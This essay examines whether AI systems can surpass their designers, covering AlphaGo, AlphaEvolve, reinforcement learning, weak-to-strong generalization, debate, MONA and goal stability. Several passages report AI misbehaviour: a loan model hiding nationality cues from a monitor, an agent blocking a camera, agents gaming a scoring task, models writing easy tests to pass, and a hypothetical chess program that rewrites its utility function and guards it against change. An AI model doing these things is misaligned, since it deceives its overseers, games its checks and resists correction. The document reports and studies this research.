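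Häggström replied that the theorem depends on treating all objectives as equally likely, which is mathematically the same as giving every candidate a random score, independent of the others. In biology, it would mean that changing one letter of an animal's DNA was as drastic as replacing the whole sequence. Real organisms with nearly identical DNA usually have similar chances of survival, so a search that makes small changes to what already works can do much better than a blind search. Häggström noted that people have at least a rough idea of how the scores vary in almost all practical problems.

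Dembski and Marks answered Häggström, and *Häggström* (2007), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, announced his reply under the heading "Uniform distribution is a model assumption". Dembski and Marks (2009) acknowledged that some searches appear to outperform others in practice. They based the uniform distribution on Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which someone who knows nothing about the possibilities should treat them as equally likely. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it doesn't show that the possibilities are in fact equally likely.

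They can still ask where the helpful structure came from. In evolution, it came from the environment. The answer is less simple for an AI system, because engineers often build its environment by programming the rules of a game or a simulator. But programming the rules of Go takes very little knowledge of how to play it well.

As Ashby's plumber example shows, the size of a choice depends on the options available to the person choosing. Dembski and Marks overstate the designer's contribution because they compare a good search with every possible search. The designer may only have chosen among four standard algorithms, which is a choice of 2 bits, and may not have known any of the eight good strategies. The 6 bits of active information measure how well the search suits the problem, which can be much more than its designer understood.

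### Go, with and without human games

The best-known move that no designer planned is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won in March 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a move players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project, says Go players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake.

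People supplied much of AlphaGo's knowledge. It first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its designers also gave it the rules, a search procedure and some hand-made descriptions of the board. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play move 37. AlphaGo played the move because its search rated it highly, even though it was unlikely based on the human games AlphaGo had learned from.

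One famous move can't show how much the human examples helped or hindered. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence because it started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared it with three players that had learned from people:

| Opponent | What it had learned from people | Result |
|---|---|---|
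| The version that beat Lee Sedol | human games and hand-made features | AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 after three days of training |
| A network with the same structure as AlphaGo Zero's | to predict human moves | AlphaGo Zero was stronger within 24 hours |
| AlphaGo Master | human games and hand-made features, followed by the same kind of self-play | a larger AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 after 40 days |

The network trained on human games was the weaker player, though it remained better at predicting human moves. It never trained by self-play, so the comparison doesn't show that human examples harm a system that later does. AlphaGo Master did train by self-play after learning from human games, but it also used hand-made features, which may have held it back more than the human games did. The results show that a system can learn to play Go well without human examples, and they are weaker evidence that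 such examples can hold a system back.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew. Silver says it found the human joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, during its 40 days of training and later discarded some of them in favour of its own. Professional players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences. Because it found the human joseki without seeing them, they are probably natural steps towards strong play, and people had not moved beyond some of them.

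AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it the rules, the definition of winning, a search procedure and a type of network suited to a grid. As Welling noted, Go also provides unlimited practice games, and a computer can score every one correctly.

### Programs, experiments and proofs

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding strategies their designers had not, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the accounts are newly documented and told by the scientists themselves. In 2017 the poker program Libratus used very large "overbets" to beat champion players, although such bets were not part of top-level play at the time. Another algorithm designed experiments in quantum optics that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. In both cases, people supplied the objective and a way to test the results. Libratus played a game with fixed rules,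 and the experiments were tested in a laboratory.

Dharna and colleagues argue that such cases counter the claim that AI can only interpolate between its training examples, at least for systems that learn from rewards. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. But they chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often a search finds something new and useful. Many of the other accounts are about specification gaming.

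AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, gives a better idea of how often machines find strategies their designers could not. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program runs and scores each version, and the best versions are then changed further. They tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

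One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries was a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The obvious method for 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method, which works for matrices of complex numbers, takes 48.

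Neither its designers nor anyone else who had worked on the problem in the 56 years since Strassen's discovery knew how to do this. But people chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. Outside mathematicians suggested many of the problems and advised on how to state them. The language model had also learned from human programs and mathematics. The 20% figure applies to problems whose answers a program can score, which excludes much of mathematics.

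A proof is harder to score than a number, unless it is in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check each step. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to test whether AI systems could solve problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected the 68 he considered most significant and difficult from the 652 that were still open. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

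Four models solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, it solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts, but two others in only one attempt out of three. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

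The low score is partly due to the test, which required a model to write its proof in Lean as well as find it. Writing a proof in Lean can be an enormous job. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its written proof took 18 pages. Others later needed 1.2 million lines to write it in Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

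Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also shows how much people contributed. Bloom chose the problems. Volunteers and researchers had already translated 50 of the 68 into Lean, and Bloom checked AI translations of the rest. The models had mathematical software, a proof checker and copies of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. No solutions existed yet, so none were included in this material. By 29 October 2026, counting all sources, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

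An AI system that appears to have discovered a solution may have found it in the literature. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Bloom pointed out that it had found solutions other people had already published. Epoch reduces this risk by using problems that were open when its test began, although an existing solution might still have gone unnoticed.

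A machine can also combine known ideas in new ways. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution used a branch of mathematics that people had developed but never successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

### Where a language model's candidates come from

Ashby's random source could produce anything, but almost all of it would be useless. A language model's attempts are also partly random, but the model has learned from human writing which continuations are likely. This makes useful attempts much more common. It may also mean that the model rarely or never produces solutions unlike anything people write.

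Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that reach the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably the ones it could already solve occasionally. They test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

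A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1%. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A model can therefore be very likely to fail on its first attempt and still be able to find the answer.

Training can raise one measure and lower the other. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
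|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it can no longer solve B, which the original model would almost always have solved within 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The trained models' solutions were also ones the original models were already fairly likely to produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly make a model more reliable at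 what it can already do, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new abilities.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reached a different conclusion after training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They tried to keep its attempts varied so that it wouldn't settle too early on a few familiar methods. The trained model solved some problems that the original didn't solve in any attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest, and some mathematical tasks showed little or no gain at large *k*. Both studies may therefore be right about the training they examined. The small model had also already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so much of its initial ability came from a stronger model.

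Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training often fails to reach harder problems. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If one attempt out of four is correct, it has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others have about −0.6, so training makes the correct approach more likely. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, even though problems like it are the ones it most needs to learn from.

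To remedy this, they first give the model 256 attempts at each training problem. They then pick ten problems it can barely solve and ten that seem just beyond its ability. A teacher model writes out reasoning for these 20 problems, and they train the original model on that reasoning before applying ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeat the whole process three times.

Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this training method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, an original model had failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. The trained models succeeded in 226 of those cases but failed in 38 where the original models had succeeded, leaving 350 failures in total.

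This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but weaker evidence that a model can do so without help, because the teacher supplied the missing reasoning. The main results compare the full method with the original models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the teacher's examples would have achieved without the rest of the method.

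Pass@256 also makes it hard to tell a new ability from a rare one. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 1%, pass@256 rises from about 23% to 92%, although the model could already solve the problem. Lucky guesses can also raise the score. Answers in the AIME competition, which supplied two of the three test sets, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would hit the right one about 23% of the time. Proofs are a better test in this respect, because a lucky guess at the conclusion wouldn't pass a checker such as Lean.

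In practice, it matters whether a language model produces a solution often enough for someone to find it. A nonzero probability is too weak a standard for saying that the solution was already in the original model, because in principle a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. By that standard, the solution was also in Ashby's cubic centimetre of air.

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making it more likely to give answers it could already produce, the model can still find things its designers didn't know. Suppose a model produces a proof of an open problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises that to once in ten. The model could have written the proof before the training, but no one, including its designers, had the proof until the model wrote it.

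## Does the designer's ability to judge set a ceiling?

If a language model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, a person or a program has to pick it out from the other 9,999. The proof checker Lean can do this without any mathematical insight. A program can detect checkmate without being good at chess, and a clock can measure how fast a piece of software runs without anyone understanding the code. A designer who uses evaluators like these can be much worse at the task than the machine.

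Many goals have no such test. When a model gives health advice or proposes a research plan, its trainers often ask people which answer is better, or train a second model to predict what people would prefer. The score is then based on opinion, and if that opinion is wrong, training teaches the system to give answers that match it.

### Judging a plan before anyone tries it

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call this kind of scoring "human prejudgement" because the rater judges an action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system's performance, because the system can't discover better strategies that its raters undervalue.

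Suppose the designer has taken the vase off the window sill, so the parcel robot's best route is now the 6-step one through the window. A rater reads the three plans and marks them out of 10. The near door gets 6 and the far door gets 7, but the window gets only 4 because climbing looks clumsy. The robot starts by using each route equally often. In every round of training, the optimiser multiplies each route's probability by its mark, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%:

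| Rounds of training | Near door | Far door | Window | Average mark | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 30% | 66% | 4% | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 4% | 96% | 0.001% | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The average mark rises, but the robot ends up slower than it was before training. After 20 rounds, it uses the window about once in 76,000 deliveries. Even if the rater then started timing deliveries, the robot would probably never show how fast the window route is.

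The low mark does this damage only because it changes the ranking. If the rater had given the window an 8 instead of the 10 it deserved, the robot would still have learned to use it. A rater can overlook some of a strategy's merits as long as they still prefer it to the alternatives.

Silver and Sutton want to replace prejudgement with what they call grounded rewards, which come from the environment. For example, trainers could score a health assistant on its user's resting heart rate and sleep, or a language tutor on exam results. People can provide grounded rewards too, for instance by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton object to human opinions only when they come before the result, as when an expert marks the recipe by predicting how the cake will turn out.

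Silver and Sutton support this with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that moving beyond each way of thinking required experiments. But people ran those experiments, and other people eventually accepted the results, so the limit set by human judgment can rise if the judges see the results.

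A grounded reward can also leave something out, as the step count does when the vase is on the sill. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users report how satisfied they are and using those reports to adjust how the reward combines its measurements. This brings back human judgment, but of results instead of plans. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their paper, disputes that making such agents follow human wishes is a straightforward problem that Silver and Sutton already know how to solve.

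### When checking is easier than producing

A judge may be able to recognise an answer they could never have produced. For example, 829,348,951 is the product of two primes. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will find the smaller factor, 7,919, on the thousandth division. But if somebody else suggests 7,919 and 104,729, a single multiplication confirms the answer. Faster methods exist, but no known method is practical on ordinary computers for well-chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, and checking a proposed pair of factors still takes one multiplication.

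For tasks like this, the designer's ability to check answers sets the ceiling, which is much higher than it would be if the designer had to produce them. But the check has to be very reliable if good answers are rare. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 plans and only one is good. A judge who always accepts a good plan, but also accepts 5% of bad ones, will accept the good plan and about 50 bad ones. An accepted plan then has only a 2% chance of being good. Checking factors by multiplying them avoids this problem because the wrong factors never give the right product.

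Checking can also be slow. A person can quickly confirm that a diet meets a calorie limit, but might have to wait decades to learn how it affects the heart. Trainers who can't wait must use an earlier sign, such as blood pressure, or ask an expert to predict the outcome, which again relies on prejudgement.

A system can also raise its marks by making its mistakes harder to notice, as well as by making fewer of them. Even a system that isn't trying to persuade anyone can be hard to check if it is usually right, because trusting it is often reasonable and that makes its remaining errors easy to miss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who could see the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always correct, and found that it was difficult to give them useful help.

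Questions of taste are different because there may be no fact for the judge to get wrong. If the goal is a cake that one person enjoys, that person's opinion after eating it is the standard. Judgment still sets a ceiling when one rater's taste is used to represent everyone's, or when a first reaction is used in place of the person's later opinion. For example, someone might give a low rating to unfamiliar music that they would later come to love.

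### Learning from a weaker teacher

So far, the system has learned to do whatever its judge rates highest. But the system may already contain more knowledge than the judge has, and it might learn what the judge meant to reward instead of copying the judge's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a weak AI model in place of a human supervisor. The experiment had three stages:

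1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured how much of the gap the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of it.

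On 22 standard language tests, a student at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Burns and colleagues improved this by also rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

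The results were worse on other tasks. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, though they could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last task is the closest to the problem of human raters, since trainers use such predictions to reward language models.

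A student can beat its teacher partly because some mistakes are harder to copy than others. If a teacher marks one sum in five wrong at random, ordinary arithmetic is still the simplest rule that fits most of the marks. But if the teacher always forgets to carry the one, the student can learn that as a rule. Burns and colleagues found in early experiments that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate. They also found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes, but that too much training could make students copy them.

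Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiment may have been too easy. Future models will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The students had also already learned from text in which people performed the same tasks well, while an ability beyond any human's might be harder to bring out.

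They also needed correct answers to show that a student had beaten its teacher. If the weak teachers were humans and nobody knew the answers, the student might still do better than them, but they would have no direct way to confirm it.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, derives bounds on how well the student can do. It concludes that the teacher must be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, meaning it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. It also warns against training the student for too long on the teacher's labels.

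In 2026 a team of AI agents did much better than people at finding ways to train the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

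The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those answers. The student learned from a weak teacher, but the agents had a reliable evaluator to help them choose how to train it. Someone supervising a system that no one can check wouldn't have such an evaluator.

Some of the methods the agents found also worked on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. But when Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance.

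The agents also looked for shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. Anthropic suggests that evaluating ideas, rather than producing them, could become the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

### Can AI help people judge?

A person's ability to judge isn't fixed, and an AI system might improve it. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed.

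*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what human judges believed before a debate, so that the debate wouldn't get credit for what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which means they were still wrong more than four times in ten after a debate. If debate made no difference, a change this large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper counts this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result provides no evidence of transfer.

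As the title indicates, weaker AI judges didn't correct their earlier beliefs in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines a different question, which is whether a weak judge gives a stronger model more useful marks after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser or seeing only the answer. Both findings can be true, because marks can become more useful for training even if the judge still makes many mistakes.

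The second paper also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system got stronger. Debate may therefore raise the limit set by the designer's ability to judge, but not remove it.

Ordinary assistance can also help people judge, at least when they have a clear list of things to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. A reviewer has to check that each claim meets certain legal requirements. Among the 204 participants, those with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. People judging a health assistant's advice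 or an ambitious research plan don't have a similar list of requirements to check.

### Accepting a ceiling on purpose

A ceiling can also be useful. If a strategy is too complicated for anyone to judge, the designer can't tell whether it is brilliant or harmful, and might prefer a system that never learns it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train such a system. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions according to

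reward now + rewards expected later

while MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + overseer's approval

MONA's optimisation is myopic because nothing that happens after a step affects its score. The overseer's approval is far-sighted because it takes into account whether the step will be useful later, but the overseer must give it without seeing the outcome. So MONA deliberately relies on the kind of prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

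The overseer still doesn't have to be as good at the task as the system. Suppose the parcel robot's overseer always leaves by the near door out of habit, and that walking to an exit counts as one training step. The overseer can correctly predict that the rest of the walk takes 12 steps from the near door and 6 from the far door. Reaching the near door takes 3 steps and reaching the far door takes 5, so the totals are 15 and 11, and the robot learns to use the far door and beats its overseer. But if the overseer would never climb through the window, and so predicts a long walk back from there, the robot won't learn the 6-step route through it.

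Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would finish the task, and the optimisation works perfectly, the system earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. With ideal approval, which is based on the best possible strategy, the system would find that strategy.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model had to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application without the nationality, then made a decision using only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had arranged the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time.

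With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, whom it was supposed to reject, than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't detect this, but the model's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application.

Under MONA, the rewrite couldn't earn reward from the later decision, so training didn't encourage the model to plant a hint. Changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions. It scored about as well as it could without using nationality, but lower than the other model. The loss could have been as large as 30 percentage points, from 100% to 70%. The designers wanted this loss here, but someone who looked only at the scores would have picked the model that cheated.

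MONA can also prevent a system from learning good strategies. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected one as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose risks they consider low enough to manage in other ways.

The method doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the answers a test expects. It also stops working if approval depends on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a second, unchanging model made the loan decisions, the first model learned to send hints to the second.

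In practice, designers might also need to train a model to give the approval. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small simulated world from the original paper. An agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated 91.5% of the time. With ideal approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

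In Heath's best run with a learned approver, the agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have needed more training. Heath describes the work as a pilot, and it doesn't show how much a learned approver would reduce performance.

### What the evaluator ignores

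Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) make a more general claim in *Discovery Foundation Models*: "A search objective cannot recover a property that its evaluator systematically ignores." They use it to argue that AI systems for scientific discovery should also be able to revise the evaluator, but they do not test the claim.

Another MONA experiment provides a partial test. A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. An evaluator checked that each test was valid and correct, but ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. As Yang and colleagues would predict, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass, and it scored highly while its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept hidden.

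But the model trained with MONA had the same evaluator, with the same blind spot, and its code did much better on the hidden tests. MONA had only removed the reward for writing tests that would make the next step easier, and nothing in the training rewarded good coverage. The model could presumably write reasonable tests before this training, and it kept writing them because the training didn't reward it for stopping.

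The way a problem is arranged can also produce a property that the evaluator doesn't measure. The parcel robot's step counter doesn't track the vase, but if the window jams, the fastest route is through the far door and the vase survives. Yang and colleagues are right that the evaluator doesn't steer the search towards such a property, but wrong if they mean that a search can never end up with one. If ten strategies tie for the best score and three have the property, a search that picks one of the ten at random will get the property 30% of the time, however long it runs beforehand.

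Designers can use a second evaluator to look for the first one's blind spots. The hidden tests revealed poor coverage, and changing the nationality on loan applications revealed the hints. In both cases, the researchers already suspected what the first evaluator was missing, because they had set up the experiment.

A second evaluator helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. But if both learned from the same raters and miss the same faults, 10% will still get through.

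## Can a system revise or create its own goals?

A designer who finds that an evaluator leaves out something important can replace it. A system that could do this itself would depend much less on its original objective. Engineers have already built systems that write new scoring methods for the task at hand. There is an older, still mostly theoretical dispute about whether a system would ever give up its final goal for another.

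### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any person might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island, and its intelligence would not necessarily lead it to recognize the goal as silly and drop it.

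Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and his orthogonality thesis depends heavily on this narrow definition. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all that Bostrom's thesis requires.

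The orthogonality thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts won't by itself give a machine a new final goal. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Perhaps some moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, but a machine might have stronger desires that overrode them, or might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

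In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down couldn't function. He therefore defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

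Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it is given. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. But Armstrong imagines asking an agent like this to design a buildable machine with the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal has to say that even this designer would fail, that a highly motivated human society would fail after a million years of trying, and that no course of training or evolution could produce such a machine.

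Those claims are strong, but they all follow from the claim that no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist. Listing them shows what denying the thesis involves, but it doesn't add evidence against that denial. Armstrong also says that his arguments don't prove the thesis for the machines people could actually build.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how long they last. It would still be true if a highly intelligent machine had a silly goal and changed it a few days later.

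### Why an agent might refuse a new goal

The usual reason for expecting a final goal to last is that an agent would have to choose the change, and its present goal would advise against it. Critics call this the finality argument. It has three premises:

- The agent has a definite final goal.
- What the agent learns about the world doesn't alter that goal.
- The agent judges any change of goal by the goal it has now, and foresees how the change would affect its behaviour.

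*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent changes its own goal depends heavily on how it judges the change. In the paper's model, each action can include choosing the utility function, or numerical goal, that the agent will have next.

Suppose the parcel robot gets one point per delivery and can make 10 deliveries in the next 20 hours. It could also adopt a new goal that gives one point for every hour that passes, and then it would stop delivering. Its choice depends on how it does the sums:

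| How the robot judges the change | Keep the goal | Adopt the new goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it would stop delivering | 10 | 0 | keep |
| By whichever goal it would then have | 10 | 20 | change |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that it would stop | 10 | 10 | either |

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that makes the mistake in the table's middle row. The program submits its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead. It uses the command to replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

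Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already offered a proof that an agent of this general kind won't choose to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues consider their result stronger because it shows that essentially every best strategy leaves the goal unchanged, not just that one such strategy exists. The designer of such an agent doesn't have to penalise self-modification. This helps because a penalty could also discourage useful changes, such as switching to a faster version of the same program.

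These theorems describe agents that choose the action they calculate to be best. They don't show that training produces such agents. They also don't cover changes the agent doesn't choose, as when engineers retrain a robot or a fault corrupts its memory.

Even an agent that satisfies all three premises may occasionally want a new final goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that misses out on good bargains because nobody trusts it. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. An agent might also change its goal because others care what its goals are, because it already wants to become, say, more compassionate, or because part of its goal takes a lot of storage and almost never matters. In each case the agent's present goal gives it a reason to change, so the original goal still influences what replaces it.

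### Could learning change the goal?

An agent has to use its understanding of the world to apply a goal, and that understanding may change. Suppose an AI has to make as many paper clips as possible. If it turned all the paper, and everyone who uses paper, into clip-shaped objects, there would be nothing left to clip, and it would have to decide whether the objects still counted as paper clips. If it decided they didn't, it would stop well short of converting the planet.

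More exact wording helps, but technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. Early chemists believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist with an old instruction to collect phlogiston would have to give up or guess what its author would have wanted.

This objection denies that learning leaves the goal unaltered. A defender can reply that the words of the goal stay the same, but that doesn't help a designer who can't predict how the machine will later interpret them. How far the meaning can shift depends on how the system stores its goal. If the parcel robot's goal is a particular reading on the shelf's sensor, learning more about shelves can't change the goal's meaning much. However, a sensor reading is a cruder stand-in for what the designer wanted.

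A bolder objection is that a general intelligence would understand that goals need a justification, such as a value they serve, and would abandon a goal that had none. But Hume's point applies here too, because discovering that a goal has no justification gives an agent a reason to drop it only if the agent cares about having justified goals. A stamp collector can admit that nothing makes stamps important and keep collecting. People do sometimes abandon the main aim of their lives after a change of outlook, but like the villagers in Dewey's example, they have other aims to judge it by.

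It is also doubtful that most systems have a definite final goal. Armstrong notes that many possible designs, including neural networks, aren't built around a separate utility function, and neither are people. A robot trained to deliver parcels might have a mixture of tendencies, none of which overrides the rest. It would then have no fixed standard for rejecting changes to its goals, which would make those goals less stable but wouldn't make the changes any wiser.

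In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinker invents, criticises and improves while thinking. He rejects the premise that a general intelligence judges everything by a goal it already has. In his account, programmers improved chess programs from 1948 onwards by increasingly restricting them to moves likely to achieve a goal the programs could not question. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could prefer an interesting move to a winning one, invent a new game or refuse to play.

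Deutsch concludes that nobody will create a general intelligence by setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him making a similar point in response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch says human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

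Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "intelligence". If a machine planned brilliantly for a goal it could never question, Bostrom would call it intelligent and Deutsch would say it wasn't a general intelligence, but they might agree about everything it did.

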